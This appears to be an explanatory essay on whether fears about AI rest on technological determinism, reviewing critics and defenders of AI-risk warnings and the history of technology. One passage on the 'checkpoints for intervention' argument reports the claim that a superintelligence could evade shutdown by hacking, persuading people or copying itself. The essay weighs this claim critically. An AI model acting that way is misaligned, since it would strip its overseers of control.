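# Do fears about AI rest on a wrong picture of how technology develops?

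## The claim that alarm about AI misunderstands technology

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic, with one invention leading to the next, and that its development shapes society. "Hard" determinists think people have almost no choice in this process, while "soft" determinists think they have some.

Well-known scientists and business people have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control, and a few have warned that it could end the human race. Some scholars reply that such warnings assume a deterministic picture in which technology advances by itself, its products are inevitable and its progress keeps accelerating. If that picture is false, they argue, much of the fear is unfounded. The dispute is often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks,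 though definitions vary. Superintelligence means an intellect far better than any human in nearly every field.

### "AI Anxiety" and the warnings behind it

Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo made an early version of this claim in *AI Anxiety* (2017), a four-page journal comment responding to warnings from public figures. In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). In an interview that December, the physicist Stephen Hawking predicted that a machine able to match or surpass humans would "take off on its own" and redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate" (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). Bill Gates soon said that he too was concerned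 about superintelligence (BBC, *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat*). Early in 2015 Hawking and Musk signed an open letter urging caution with AI (Darrow, 2015, *Here's your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described the fear in detail in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI that improves itself escapes human control and turns on humanity.

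Johnson and Verdicchio call the fear of out-of-control AI "AI anxiety" and attribute it to sociotechnical blindness, confusion about autonomy, and an inaccurate conception of technological development. They trace it back to the first modern computers, when many people felt that a thinking machine would undermine the idea of being human. The term has since gained another sense, and *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses it for the strain on workers who fear for their jobs and skills.

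A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work. Johnson and Verdicchio use a stock exchange as their example. A trading program is code, which changes nothing in the world by itself. It can buy and sell because people have connected it to an exchange, the shares belong to real companies, and other people recognise its output as a bid. Sociotechnical blindness is the habit of looking only at the program and ignoring the rest of the system. On this view, imagining a future AI that runs without people is like imagining trading programs that keep trading after the companies have gone and nobody wants money any more.

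The example shows that AI depends on people, but not that they can steer it. A stock exchange also depends on its traders, yet no single trader can stop a crash.

Confusion about autonomy, their second diagnosis, means taking a program's limited independence for something like human free choice.

The remaining mistake Johnson and Verdicchio diagnose is that futurists jump to the end of a path of development and skip the steps. If human thought is a kind of computation, a view they regard as neither proved nor entirely refuted, a superintelligent machine with real intentions might be possible, but the route to it from present-day programs would still be far from clear. Engineers would have to make enormous technical leaps, and people would have to make many decisions about which research to fund, what hardware and software to build, where to install it, which tasks to hand over, and how to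 monitor and maintain the result. Johnson and Verdicchio concede that as AI develops further, human decisions will lie further back from what the machine does at any given moment, but they insist that those decisions will still have been part of the process. They conclude that "no future development is inevitable simply from the nature of computation." The mistake overlaps with sociotechnical blindness, because a writer who leaves people out of the system will tend to leave them out of its history too.

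That sentence is easy to accept because it rules out only the idea that computation alone settles the outcome. Competition between firms or states might still settle it, or a long series of decisions, each sensible to the person who made it, might lead to an outcome nobody chose.

Johnson and Verdicchio think people have good reason for anxiety but have aimed it at the wrong target. It should fall on those who invest in AI, design it, build it into institutions, and decide when a system has been tested enough. The promised benefits of automation may tempt these people to be negligent. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that "inadequately bounded" AI can go out of human control, and that switching it off will be more disruptive the more society has come to depend on it. People also have conflicting interests, so one should ask whose interests a given system will serve. Their maxim is "follow the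 humans". In a companion article, *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), they also worry that a misinformed public may impede AI research.

Others have since written in the same spirit. The Stone Center (2025), a research centre at the City University of New York, introduced an interview with the economist Maximilian Kasy by saying that for him the only truly scary question about AI is who controls it. In *"Predicted" Author Mona Sloane on AI's Vision for Society*, Sloane (2026) welcomes a shift in American conversation from "robot overlords" and an "allegedly inevitable" AGI to the electricity bills, noise and falling house prices that people associate with data centres. These are views about where attention should go, and they do not show that the older worry was mistaken.

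The diagnosis fits some of the public warnings better than others. It fits Hawking's, which describes a machine that takes off on its own and improves at a growing rate. It fits Musk's less well. In the longer passage quoted in CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, he also says he is inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, and he would have little reason to want that if he thought the outcome was fixed. Johnson and Verdicchio quote none of the three celebrities, and their only reference for the warnings is an open letter about autonomous weapons, so readers have to check for themselves how far Musk or Gates held the picture of technology they attack.

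### The critique as an argument

The wider critique goes further than Johnson and Verdicchio do. In outline it runs:

1. People who are alarmed about AI assume that technology drives itself, that its products are inevitable and that its progress keeps accelerating.
2. The history of technology shows otherwise.
3. Therefore the alarm is misplaced.

The conclusion that the alarm is unfounded follows only if nothing else supports it. People can reach a true belief by bad reasoning. For example, a smoker who fears cancer because of a horoscope still has reason to fear cancer. The critique therefore fails if history doesn't show what the critics say it shows, or if the alarm doesn't depend on the assumptions they criticize.

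Critics have to address several assumptions about history separately, since some could be true and others false. Technology might have no course of its own and still progress ever faster. People might have held back some inventions but failed to hold back those that brought military or commercial advantage. A single case therefore settles little. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a technology ethicist's article in Discover, gives the example of smartphones, which seemed like a fact of life for about fifteen years, until evidence of harm to teenagers led school districts across the United States to ban them. This is a fair reply to the view that established use can never shrink. But the bans came after the phones had spread almost everywhere, and they restrict where children may use a device that companies still make and improve. Critics need other examples to show that societies can decline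 to build a powerful technology in the first place.

The extra premise is also open to doubt, because some warnings about AI don't assume that technology drives itself or accelerates. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe how researchers easily repurposed an AI system built to design medicines so that it proposed thousands of possible chemical warfare agents. The danger in that case is what a malicious person might do with a tool that already exists. Nor does a warning have to assume that change will be fast. *AI is not normal technology* replies to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, as those of earlier inventions did. It argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from everything before it. This is logically sound, but it is not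 evidence that AI's transformation will differ in kind.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which is very close to Johnson and Verdicchio's point about skipped steps. The argument is that before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control over the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off, and they could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the shortest version of the argument, which is "don't build one."

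Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would find ways around the checkpoints that come after it is built, for instance by hacking, persuading people or copying itself. This reply is weaker than it looks, because they infer the machine's powers from the definition of superintelligence. Johnson and Verdicchio could fairly object that this argument also jumps to the endpoint.

The answer about the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build, is better because it concerns people. They would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous, and rivals would then have to agree not to build it. New models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, and competitors have reasons to play down risks. By January 2025, when Swoboda and colleagues wrote, no leading AI company had joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. (Risto Uuk, one of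 Swoboda's co-authors, works at that institute.) So people may not use a decision point even when one exists. The believers in AI risk whom Swoboda and colleagues cite hold much the same view of human agency as their critics. They ask governments and firms to act because they think action could change the result.

A related objection applies to the maxim "follow the humans". Some critics say that serious risk from AI always involves human frailty, such as carelessness, greed or lack of foresight, so remedies for frailty would be enough. Swoboda and colleagues offer a counterexample in which separate researchers each act reasonably and their results combine into something dangerous. A defender can answer that the failure to coordinate was itself a frailty. They point out that every harm from any technology can then be traced back to human frailty, which makes the claim trivially true. The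 claim that human decisions lie somewhere behind every AI system is trivially true in the same way. The useful information is who could have decided differently, what they would have had to give up, and whether they would have known in time.

### What the two sides disagree about

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, argue that the prominent disputes over AI's future are largely about how technology changes, though critics and believers often talk as though they were about what computers can do. Fisher and Severini think heuristics, metaphors and beliefs about history shape these disputes more than technical knowledge does. Their argument is an interpretation of what the two sides have written and is not based on a survey or experiment.

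Fisher and Severini start from a May 2023 statement in which many AI researchers warned of extinction from AI. Within two weeks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was presenting it as the warning of scientists and experts in general. But experts disagreed about whether AGI would be a blessing or a catastrophe, and about whether the world is heading towards an AGI that transforms society at all. Fisher and Severini consider the second question more basic and study it in the rest of their paper.

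One of two camps in this debate, the "transformationalists", believes that continued AI development will change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists call this change inevitable. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that the process that would bring it about could not yet be predicted and was "not important". The inventor Ray Kurzweil attributes the change to a law of accelerating progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called the coming future "unstoppable". Weak transformationalists call the change likely. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that it depended on present technological trends continuing and superintelligence proving feasible, and he thought both conditions would probably hold.

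"Skeptics" doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Weak skeptics are willing to forecast far ahead but dispute the rate of growth or the model. The forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, expects growth to level off, whereas Kurzweil expects it to continue. Strong skeptics think that long-range forecasts of technology mean little or deserve low priority. Fisher and Severini count the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu as strong skeptics. Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

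If belief in inevitable progress is an error, some of AI's greatest enthusiasts make it at least as plainly as the people who are afraid. Altman expects the unstoppable future to be "unimaginably great", and Kurzweil calls it our destiny. The skeptics make assumptions too. Fisher and Severini remark that when Modis treats levelling-off as a natural law of growth, he needs as much justification as Kurzweil does.

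They say everyone in the debate must answer three questions, openly or by assumption. Is intelligence possible outside biology, and would people recognise it? How far ahead can people sensibly predict technology? Will technological development keep growing exponentially, hold steady or stagnate? For the last question, they offer a simple scheme in which B is the growth of bottlenecks, the obstacles to further progress, and I is the growth of innovations that overcome them.

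| Relation | Fisher and Severini's name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| B > I | Stagnation | Each new advance takes more time and effort than the last |
| B = I | Steady state | New ideas keep pace with new obstacles |
| B < I | Singularity | Each advance makes the next one cheaper |

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden, since they need a favourable answer to all three questions, and strong transformationalists need to be certain of it. This counts against anyone who calls AGI inevitable, but much less against a warning, because it is reasonable to take precautions against an event that is only fairly likely, and weak transformationalists claim no more than that.

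Fisher and Severini also hold that none of the three questions can be answered with scientific proof. This may be true of the first, although a machine that outperformed people at most tasks would have large effects whether or not philosophers agreed it was intelligent. The claim seems too strong for the third. They themselves cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. This is a measurement, and it bears directly on whether bottlenecks are outpacing innovations.

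## Does technology develop by itself?

Autonomous technology is the idea that technological change as a whole follows a course that nobody controls. An autonomous machine, by contrast, is a single device or program that acts without step-by-step human instruction. A country full of self-driving cars might still control how its technology develops, while a country that uses only hand tools might lack that control.

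People often treat two separate claims about technology as one. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes them in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*. The first is that technology develops by its own laws, with little or no room for human choice. The second is that technology, once it exists, determines what becomes of society. Either could be true without the other. Inventions might come in a fixed order while societies remained free to decide what to do with them, or people might freely choose a design that then governs them. Van de Poel takes an example of the latter from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the late 1960s, American universities put up concrete buildings and huge plazas to defuse student demonstrations. Nothing in the development of concrete required those plazas, but the planners expected them to change how students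 behaved.

Even if technology does not follow its own laws, an AI system that people freely chose to build could still change society in ways they cannot easily undo.

### The case for an internal logic

*The Technological Society*, by the French thinker Jacques Ellul, is one of the best-known statements of the idea that technology is autonomous. Ellul wrote about "technique", by which he meant a way of relating to the world that prizes efficiency, covering much more than machines. According to van de Poel, Ellul thought that technique develops largely independently of human choice. Ellul did accept that people choose. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that, in Ellul's view, people choose under pressure and technique supplies the answer. A mill owner may legally buy any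 loom he likes, but if one weaves cloth at half the cost of the others, he has little real choice.

But efficiency is always relative to a purpose. The cheaper loom is efficient at making cloth, while a different loom might be better at keeping weavers in work. Ellul's argument is therefore strongest for a society that already values output above most other things. He would probably have agreed, since he complained that this priority was spreading.

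The American critic Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", in which people serve as cogs. He saw the first machine in the organised labour that built the pyramids in ancient Egypt. Leo Marx (2010), in *Technology*, objects that this leaves out the physical equipment that any machine must have. The example is still useful because it describes a system made almost entirely of people, most of whom controlled nothing. Van de Poel finds the idea that people shape technology in Mumford's 1934 work, but the idea that technology is an autonomous force in his 1967 work.

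The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued the case more cautiously and took the two claims one at a time. He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner believed that the technology of production follows a single path. Societies cannot reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He limited this to societies that want to develop such technology at all, and he offered three pieces of evidence:

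- Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a common frontier.
- Technology makes few leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700.
- Many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

He explained the sequence by saying that people can build only what they understand and what their industries are able to make. Hero of Alexandria had a small steam engine in antiquity, but a steam industry wasn't possible until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders accurately. James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Dafoe describes a similar delay in AI. Researchers knew how to train neural networks by gradient descent, which means adjusting a network little by little to reduce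 its errors, long before computing became cheap enough for the method to have much effect.

Heilbroner called his evidence only suggestive. It supports the claim that inventions come in a certain order much better than the claim that one invention compels the next. Accurate iron casting made the steam engine possible but did not oblige anyone to build one. His own examples show how much depended on social conditions. Manufacturers in France and then England introduced interchangeable parts, but the system failed to take root in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

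Heilbroner was even more cautious about the effects of technology. Nineteenth-century factories needed semiskilled or unskilled workers who kept to the machines' timetable, whereas earlier craftsmen had worked at home or in small shops, and their hours varied a good deal. To that extent, the steam-mill did shape social relations. But the Soviet Union used much the same machinery as the capitalist countries, so he thought Karl Marx should have written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". He called his view "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James.

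The hand-mill half of Karl Marx's remark is also open to doubt. In *Marx and the Machine*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites work by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills. They preferred central water-mills because these made it easier to extract dues from the peasants. If so, the lords were choosing the mill that suited their power.

Scholars disagree about how to read the last of the classic works, Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Dafoe counts Winner among the writers who described technology as autonomous. Van de Poel reads him as saying that technology often appears autonomous because people misconceive it, whereas Ellul thought it was autonomous by nature. Dafoe also credits Winner with the argument that a society producing one invention after another may drift on a "sea of unintended consequences". This argument does not assume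 that technological development follows laws. People choose each invention without foreseeing its effects, so the result is one that nobody chose.

### How the bicycle got its shape

From about 1980, many sociologists and historians turned away from such large claims and studied how particular designs came about. Their approach, social constructivism, holds that the interests and choices of social groups decide what form a technology takes. Its standard case is the bicycle, which Pinch and Bijker (1984) used in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* to show how a design prevails. They describe development as alternating variation and selection, in which inventors produce rival versions and only some survive. To explain why those versions survive, a historian has to ask which groups had an interest in the object and what each wanted from it. A fault in the design counts as a problem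 only if some group experiences it as one.

The main bicycle design of the 1870s was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. *Revolutions that freed the masses*, a history from Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers, explains that bicycles had no gears, so a larger wheel meant a higher speed. Makers enlarged the front wheel to as much as 1.5 metres. Riders often tipped over, and the design shut women out. British Online Archives' *From the archive cycling to equality* describes the high-wheeler's enthusiasts as sporting young men. It gave them the speed they wanted, but it was dangerous or useless for people who simply wanted to get about.

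Some makers tried to keep the high-wheeler but make it safer, with "safety ordinaries" such as the Xtraordinary (1878), the Facile (1879) and the Club Safety (1885). Harry Lawson instead tried a lower machine, the Bicyclette. The surviving example described in the Science Museum Group's *Lawson 'Bicyclette', 1879* has a front wheel of about one metre and weighs 46 kilograms. The museum labels it the "first step in the evolution of the modern safety cycle".

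Pinch and Bijker object to this kind of history, which draws a straight line from early machines to the modern bicycle, places Lawson's Bicyclette on it and treats the safety ordinaries as amusing oddities. But in the 1880s manufacturers sold some of the safety ordinaries, while the Bicyclette failed in the market. Cyclists of the time regarded the designs as serious rivals, and people can tell only in hindsight which one led towards the modern bicycle.

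*The Social Construction*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, outlines the equally indirect success of the air-filled tyre. John Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it at first, because it was ugly and awkward to engineer, and racing cyclists did not mind vibration. Then it turned out to be faster. At the National Cyclists' Union championships of 1890, R. J. Mecredy rode on air tyres and won all the races for safety bicycles. Racers accepted the tyre, and so did other groups. By 1898 people took the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame for granted as parts of a bicycle.

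Constructivists call this settling of a dispute "closure". Sometimes a manufacturer achieves it merely by advertising that a problem has gone away. The groups accepted the air tyre as the answer to a different problem from the one Dunlop had set out to solve.

The bicycle's history is good evidence against a single line of development. It is weaker evidence that whatever design emerges could have been different, a further claim that Klein and Kleinman set out in explaining the constructivist approach in *The Social Construction of Technology*. Several designs competed at the start, but that does not prove that more than one could have won. The air tyre won because it was faster, and its speed depended on the physical properties of rubber and roads, not on negotiation between social groups. Van de Poel similarly objects that the constructivist model gives the state of technical knowledge no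 independent place. A constructivist could reply that speed counted for so much only because racers had influence. In a country without racing, the tyre would have had to win on comfort, but it was comfortable too, so it might have won there as well.

Other critics think the model neglects power. In *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, Rosen questions how Pinch and Bijker define the relevant groups and whether they can account for conflicts between them. He also considers the wider society. A group may know what it wants and be unable to get it. Women had reason to want a different bicycle throughout the years of the high-wheeler, but they did not control what manufacturers sold.

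### The word "technology"

Leo Marx, a historian of American culture, argues that the word "technology" encourages people to treat an abstraction as an agent. The word entered English in the seventeenth century as the name for a branch of learning about the mechanic arts, the old term for practical crafts and trades. Arnold Toynbee did not use it when he lectured on the Industrial Revolution in 1880–81, and spoke instead of inventions and improvements. The modern sense caught on among American intellectuals around 1900 and among the general public only in the 1930s.

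Marx thinks people needed the word "technology" because "machinery" no longer covered what they wanted to describe. A spinning machine was an object that one could point to. A railway consisted of locomotives, tracks and stations, but also of a large corporation, specialised knowledge, a trained workforce, standard track gauges and standard time zones. But the new word was so vague that people could easily forget the corporation and the workforce and picture only the locomotive. Marx calls this reification, which means treating a human activity as if it were a thing. People then make the thing the subject of an active verb. They say, for example, that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern agriculture and sent Black farm workers to the northern cities, which leaves out the landowners who bought the machines. Marx concludes that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen."

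The media scholar Nathan Schneider finds the same habit in talk about AI. In *Technology as "an all-purpose agent of change"*, he describes people who hope AI will solve the climate crisis that politics has failed to solve, and others who fear a rogue AI but neglect the politics of arms races. He advises his students to avoid the word "technology" and name the particular thing they mean. He adds that he is not telling anyone to ignore existential risk.

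This is good advice, but it settles less than Marx supposes. Suppose a historian rewrites the sentence about cotton as "Landowners bought picking machines and dismissed their workers, who went north." The new sentence has people in it and is more accurate, but we still can't tell from it whether a landowner who kept his workers could have stayed in business. Similarly, inflation is an abstraction made up of many people's decisions about prices, but people who say it wiped out their savings are right that something happened which they could not stop.

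### Momentum and scale

Van de Poel favours a middle view, in which technology and society develop together and neither fully determines the other. He draws partly on technological momentum, an idea from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power. A young system is fairly easy to redirect, since few people have put money into it or built their careers on it. As it grows, investors sink capital into equipment, engineers acquire skills that are useful nowhere else, and governments write rules around it. Changing the gauge of an experimental railway, for example, means relaying only a few miles of track, but once that gauge is the national standard, the whole network has to be relaid and the trains replaced or altered. Because the resistance comes at least partly from organisations, money and law, a system can become very hard to steer even if no inner logic drives its development.

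While a technology is young, people can change it but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it has become too entrenched to change easily. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after the scholar who described it in 1980. Van de Poel suggests postponing the entrenchment and treating a new technology's introduction as an experiment from which society can learn.

Hughes's work on British electricity, as Dafoe recounts it to 80,000 Hours, shows that a society can keep to a preference for a long time and still give it up. Britain had many small power systems under local control, which Hughes thought suited the country's idea of democracy. When their costs became excessive, Britain moved towards a national grid. Ellul's view doesn't easily explain why the change took so long, and a purely constructivist view doesn't easily explain why it happened. Dafoe suspects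 that scholars exaggerate momentum, because some technologies were more practical than their rivals from the beginning. Momentum and practical merit are hard to tell apart afterwards, since a system that won on its merits also accumulates investment and rules.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that when he began his doctorate at Cornell, he wanted to explain long-run trends, but his department said that this was technological determinism and that nobody serious held that position. In a 2015 article, he tried to rehabilitate the idea. He complained that "technological determinism" had become mainly a term for dismissing other people's views, and proposed using it for any claim that puts more weight than usual on technology's independence or on its power to shape society. He described several such claims in the interview.

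| Kind of claim | What it holds | Dafoe's example |
|---|---|---|
| Technological politics | People build political aims into objects, which then shape how others behave | Straight Parisian boulevards helped cavalry reach riots |
| Technological momentum | A system becomes harder to change as people invest in it | American cities spread out around the car |
| Unintended consequences | Unforeseen effects carry society along | Winner's image of a sea |
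| Long-run patterns | Over long periods technology becomes more capable, whatever particular people intend | Faster transport, taller buildings, more durable materials |

A scholar can accept one row and reject another. Technological politics even requires deliberate human choice, because somebody has to have the political aim.

Dafoe also noticed that scholars' answers depend on how closely they look. Those who study particular decisions, through interviews and detailed records, tend to find people making choices, while those who study centuries tend to find a pattern. Constructivists may say that the second group is too far from the evidence to see the people involved. Dafoe thinks some causes are visible only over long periods. Wars, for instance, are rare in the few years a close study covers but common over centuries.

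He compares the dispute to an imaginary science of waves. Some of its researchers find that wind makes ripples, and others that thrown stones make waves. Then a colleague who has travelled the world reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, though she cannot explain how the Moon could pull on water. The others would be wrong to dismiss her, because the pattern is real and they could never have found it by studying ripples.

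The comparison shows how both sides could be right. A history of the bicycle can explain why cyclists ended up with the air tyre, and a history of transport over several centuries can explain why people came to travel faster. The two explanations are compatible because they answer different questions.

But technology differs from tides. The Moon is separate from the water and would still pull on it if all the ripples stopped, whereas a long-run trend in technology consists of what people do and would end if enough of them did something else. Dafoe accepts that determinists must explain what sustains the trend, and he proposes economic and military competition. The evidence for such a trend is also poorer, because an observer can watch thousands of tides but there is only one history of the world, and its successes are easier to see than its dead ends. Pinch and Bijker's warning about drawing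 straight lines in hindsight applies at least as much to a thousand years of history as to the twenty years that produced the modern bicycle.

### Who controls the sum of the decisions?

Technology can follow a course that nobody steers without having a will of its own. *Technological inevitability* (2008) describes how this could happen through ordinary self-interest. People develop a new technology because they see a chance to gain from it. Some fail and some succeed, and over time they make use of most of what it can do. Others gain by changing institutions to suit it. In hindsight, the technology would look much as if it had followed an internal logic, although each person was only pursuing an advantage.

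The same essay rejects this as a general account of history because some technologies, such as the water-mill in the ancient world and the Betamax video recorder, never reached full development. The water-mill is a good counterexample, since a whole civilisation left a useful machine largely undeveloped. Betamax is a poor one, because the buyers who passed it over bought a rival make of video recorder, which did nothing to stop home video.

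Heilbroner thought technological determinism was mainly a problem of a particular period, when technical change had been unleashed but the means of guiding it were still rudimentary. Under a market system, he wrote, buyers and sellers largely governed which inventions appeared and how they spread, and the prevailing belief in leaving markets alone kept governments from softening the effects. Technology therefore struck people as an impersonal force. He expected the problem to last until there was far more public control than existed in 1967. On this view, how autonomous technology is depends on a society's institutions.

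Johnson and Verdicchio are therefore right that human decisions will have gone into any future AI, as they went into every stage of the bicycle's development. Dunlop decided to make an air tyre, Mecredy to race on it, and manufacturers to fit it, but none of them decided what the bicycle of 1898 would be.

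## Is any technology inevitable?

People who call a technology inevitable can mean at least four things:

- Someone will build it eventually.
- It will arrive at about a given date.
- It will take a given form.
- Nobody will be able to refuse it.

Movable type shows how the claim about eventual arrival can be right while the others are wrong. Craftsmen in China made it about four centuries before Gutenberg did in Europe. That fits the idea that somebody was bound to think of it, but the gap was long, and the Chinese type was baked clay while Gutenberg's was cast metal. Most Chinese printers also did without movable type for centuries more, because their script has thousands of characters, and carving a whole page into a woodblock was often easier than making and sorting separate pieces.

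Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a careful version of the claim about eventual arrival. He proposes that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He gives no dates, and he refers to capabilities, such as flight, not particular machines, such as the biplane.

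His condition, that research continues, can fail. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had passed the alarm on and a nuclear war had followed, research might have stopped for a very long time. People might also continue research in general but agree not to develop one capability. The conjecture implies that no such agreement lasts forever, and this is the claim that needs evidence.

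Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, claim a good deal more. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They believe that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, at least to a first approximation, so that people will end up with much the same inventions, in much the same sequence, whatever they now choose. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will still reach the bottom. Their argument has four premises:

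1. Once the prerequisites for an invention exist, somebody soon makes it.
2. Separate societies with similar problems arrive at the same solutions.
3. Societies cannot forgo a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage.
4. AI that replaces human workers entirely will give such an advantage.

They conclude that this kind of AI is inevitable, but they are not alarmed. They expect enormous benefits, including cures that greatly lengthen human life. They end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

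### Inventions made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a long list of inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton later called multiple discovery "in principle the dominant pattern" in science, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, and said that the discoveries needing special explanation were those made only once.

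Barnett and colleagues add examples of near-simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and for Elisha Gray filed papers at the patent office for nearly identical telephones. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937.

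These cases are good evidence that particular inventors are often replaceable. If Bell had fallen ill that winter, the world would still have had a telephone, probably not much later. They are weaker evidence that a whole society could not have gone without the invention. Hall and Héroult lived an ocean apart, but they had learned much the same chemistry, and both lived in industrial economies that had a use for cheap aluminium. A list of multiple inventions also leaves out delays, such as when people could have made something in 1886 but nobody thought of it for another fifty years. A defender of Merton can answer that many discoveries look unique only because rivals stopped work when they heard the news. That is plausible, but it is hard to count the rivals who stopped.

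Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, about two years later. This is only one case, and the 2020 date is an estimate. The comparison also treats computing power as the only thing that was missing.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago argues that particular choices brought general AI decades closer. (Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which aims to build AI that serves individual people, so he has a commercial interest too.) For example, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return, and it later released ChatGPT although most people inside the company did not expect it to succeed. These choices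 are real, but "decades" is a guess. Drago supports it by noting that experts' forecasts have become much shorter since 2020, but that shows a change in expectations, not how long the work would have taken if those choices had been different.

Allan Dafoe's account of timing is compatible with both sides. The history of neural networks suggests that the price of computing sets an earliest date for a breakthrough. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that it also sets a rough latest date, because once computing is cheap enough, any doctoral student can experiment, and somebody will find the method and notice how useful it is. This argument is good for methods that a student can discover, but weaker for a system like GPT-4, which only a handful of organisations could afford to train. If none of them had wanted to spend the money in 2022, such a system might not have arrived until the price fell or someone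 else was willing to pay.

### Separate civilisations

Bell and Gray belonged to the same society, so a better test is to compare societies that had no contact. Barnett and colleagues compare Spain with the Aztec empire that Hernán Cortés reached in 1519. The two had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids around public squares, dyed cotton clothing, currency, a concept of zero, and a monarch who ruled through nobles, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues liken this to the way vertebrates and cephalopods, such as the octopus, separately evolved eyes that work like a camera. The researchers infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

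The comparison leaves out that Spain had ocean-going ships, iron tools and guns, while the Aztecs had none of these. Someone could use these differences to argue that technology diverges. The biological comparison has the same weakness. As Drago remarks, spiders have eight eyes and people have two, and both have survived.

Drago's main counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things that separate civilisations invented. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but had no carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull them, but Drago replies that people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows. The Maya built raised roads, one of which ran for more than sixty miles, and the Incas had llamas but loaded them with packs. Drago's account of the Maya is second-hand, quoted from a blog post. A determinist could also answer that a handcart is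 not much better than a porter on a steep or muddy path. That may well be true, but it would mean that the cart was the efficient solution only in places with suitable ground and animals, which is a much weaker claim than the one Barnett and colleagues make.

Drago also gives examples of technologies that people lost. In the second century BC the Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Roman concrete disappeared for almost two thousand years. Builders and engineers eventually made things as good or better, so these cases don't refute the claim that technologies eventually arrive. But they seriously weaken any claim about when they will arrive, because a delay of fifteen centuries is longer than most states have existed.

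Carts reached Mexico only when the Spanish brought them. The best argument for inevitability starts from cases like this, in which a stronger society arrives and imposes its way of doing things.

### Does competition leave any choice?

Dafoe's theory, military-economic adaptationism, holds that competition for power and wealth forces societies onto similar technological paths. Opponents of determinism often say that a technology only opens a door. Dafoe replied in his interview with 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition forces people through it.

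Groups are free at first to ignore a new technology, and many may do so. But if one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, its neighbours have to adopt it too or risk losing their resources to that group. A society that refuses may last for generations, but over centuries the ways of life that remain are mostly those of societies that could support and defend themselves. Dafoe's doctoral thesis adds the environment as a further test, since a society can defeat all its neighbours and still ruin the land it lives on.

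One objection is that governments seldom think about invasion when they adopt a new technology. Dafoe answers that rulers and firms act on what they expect their rivals to do, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of learning from crashes. He accepts that this makes the theory harder to check, because an observer could attribute the same behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness, and that military competition has declined a good deal in modern times.

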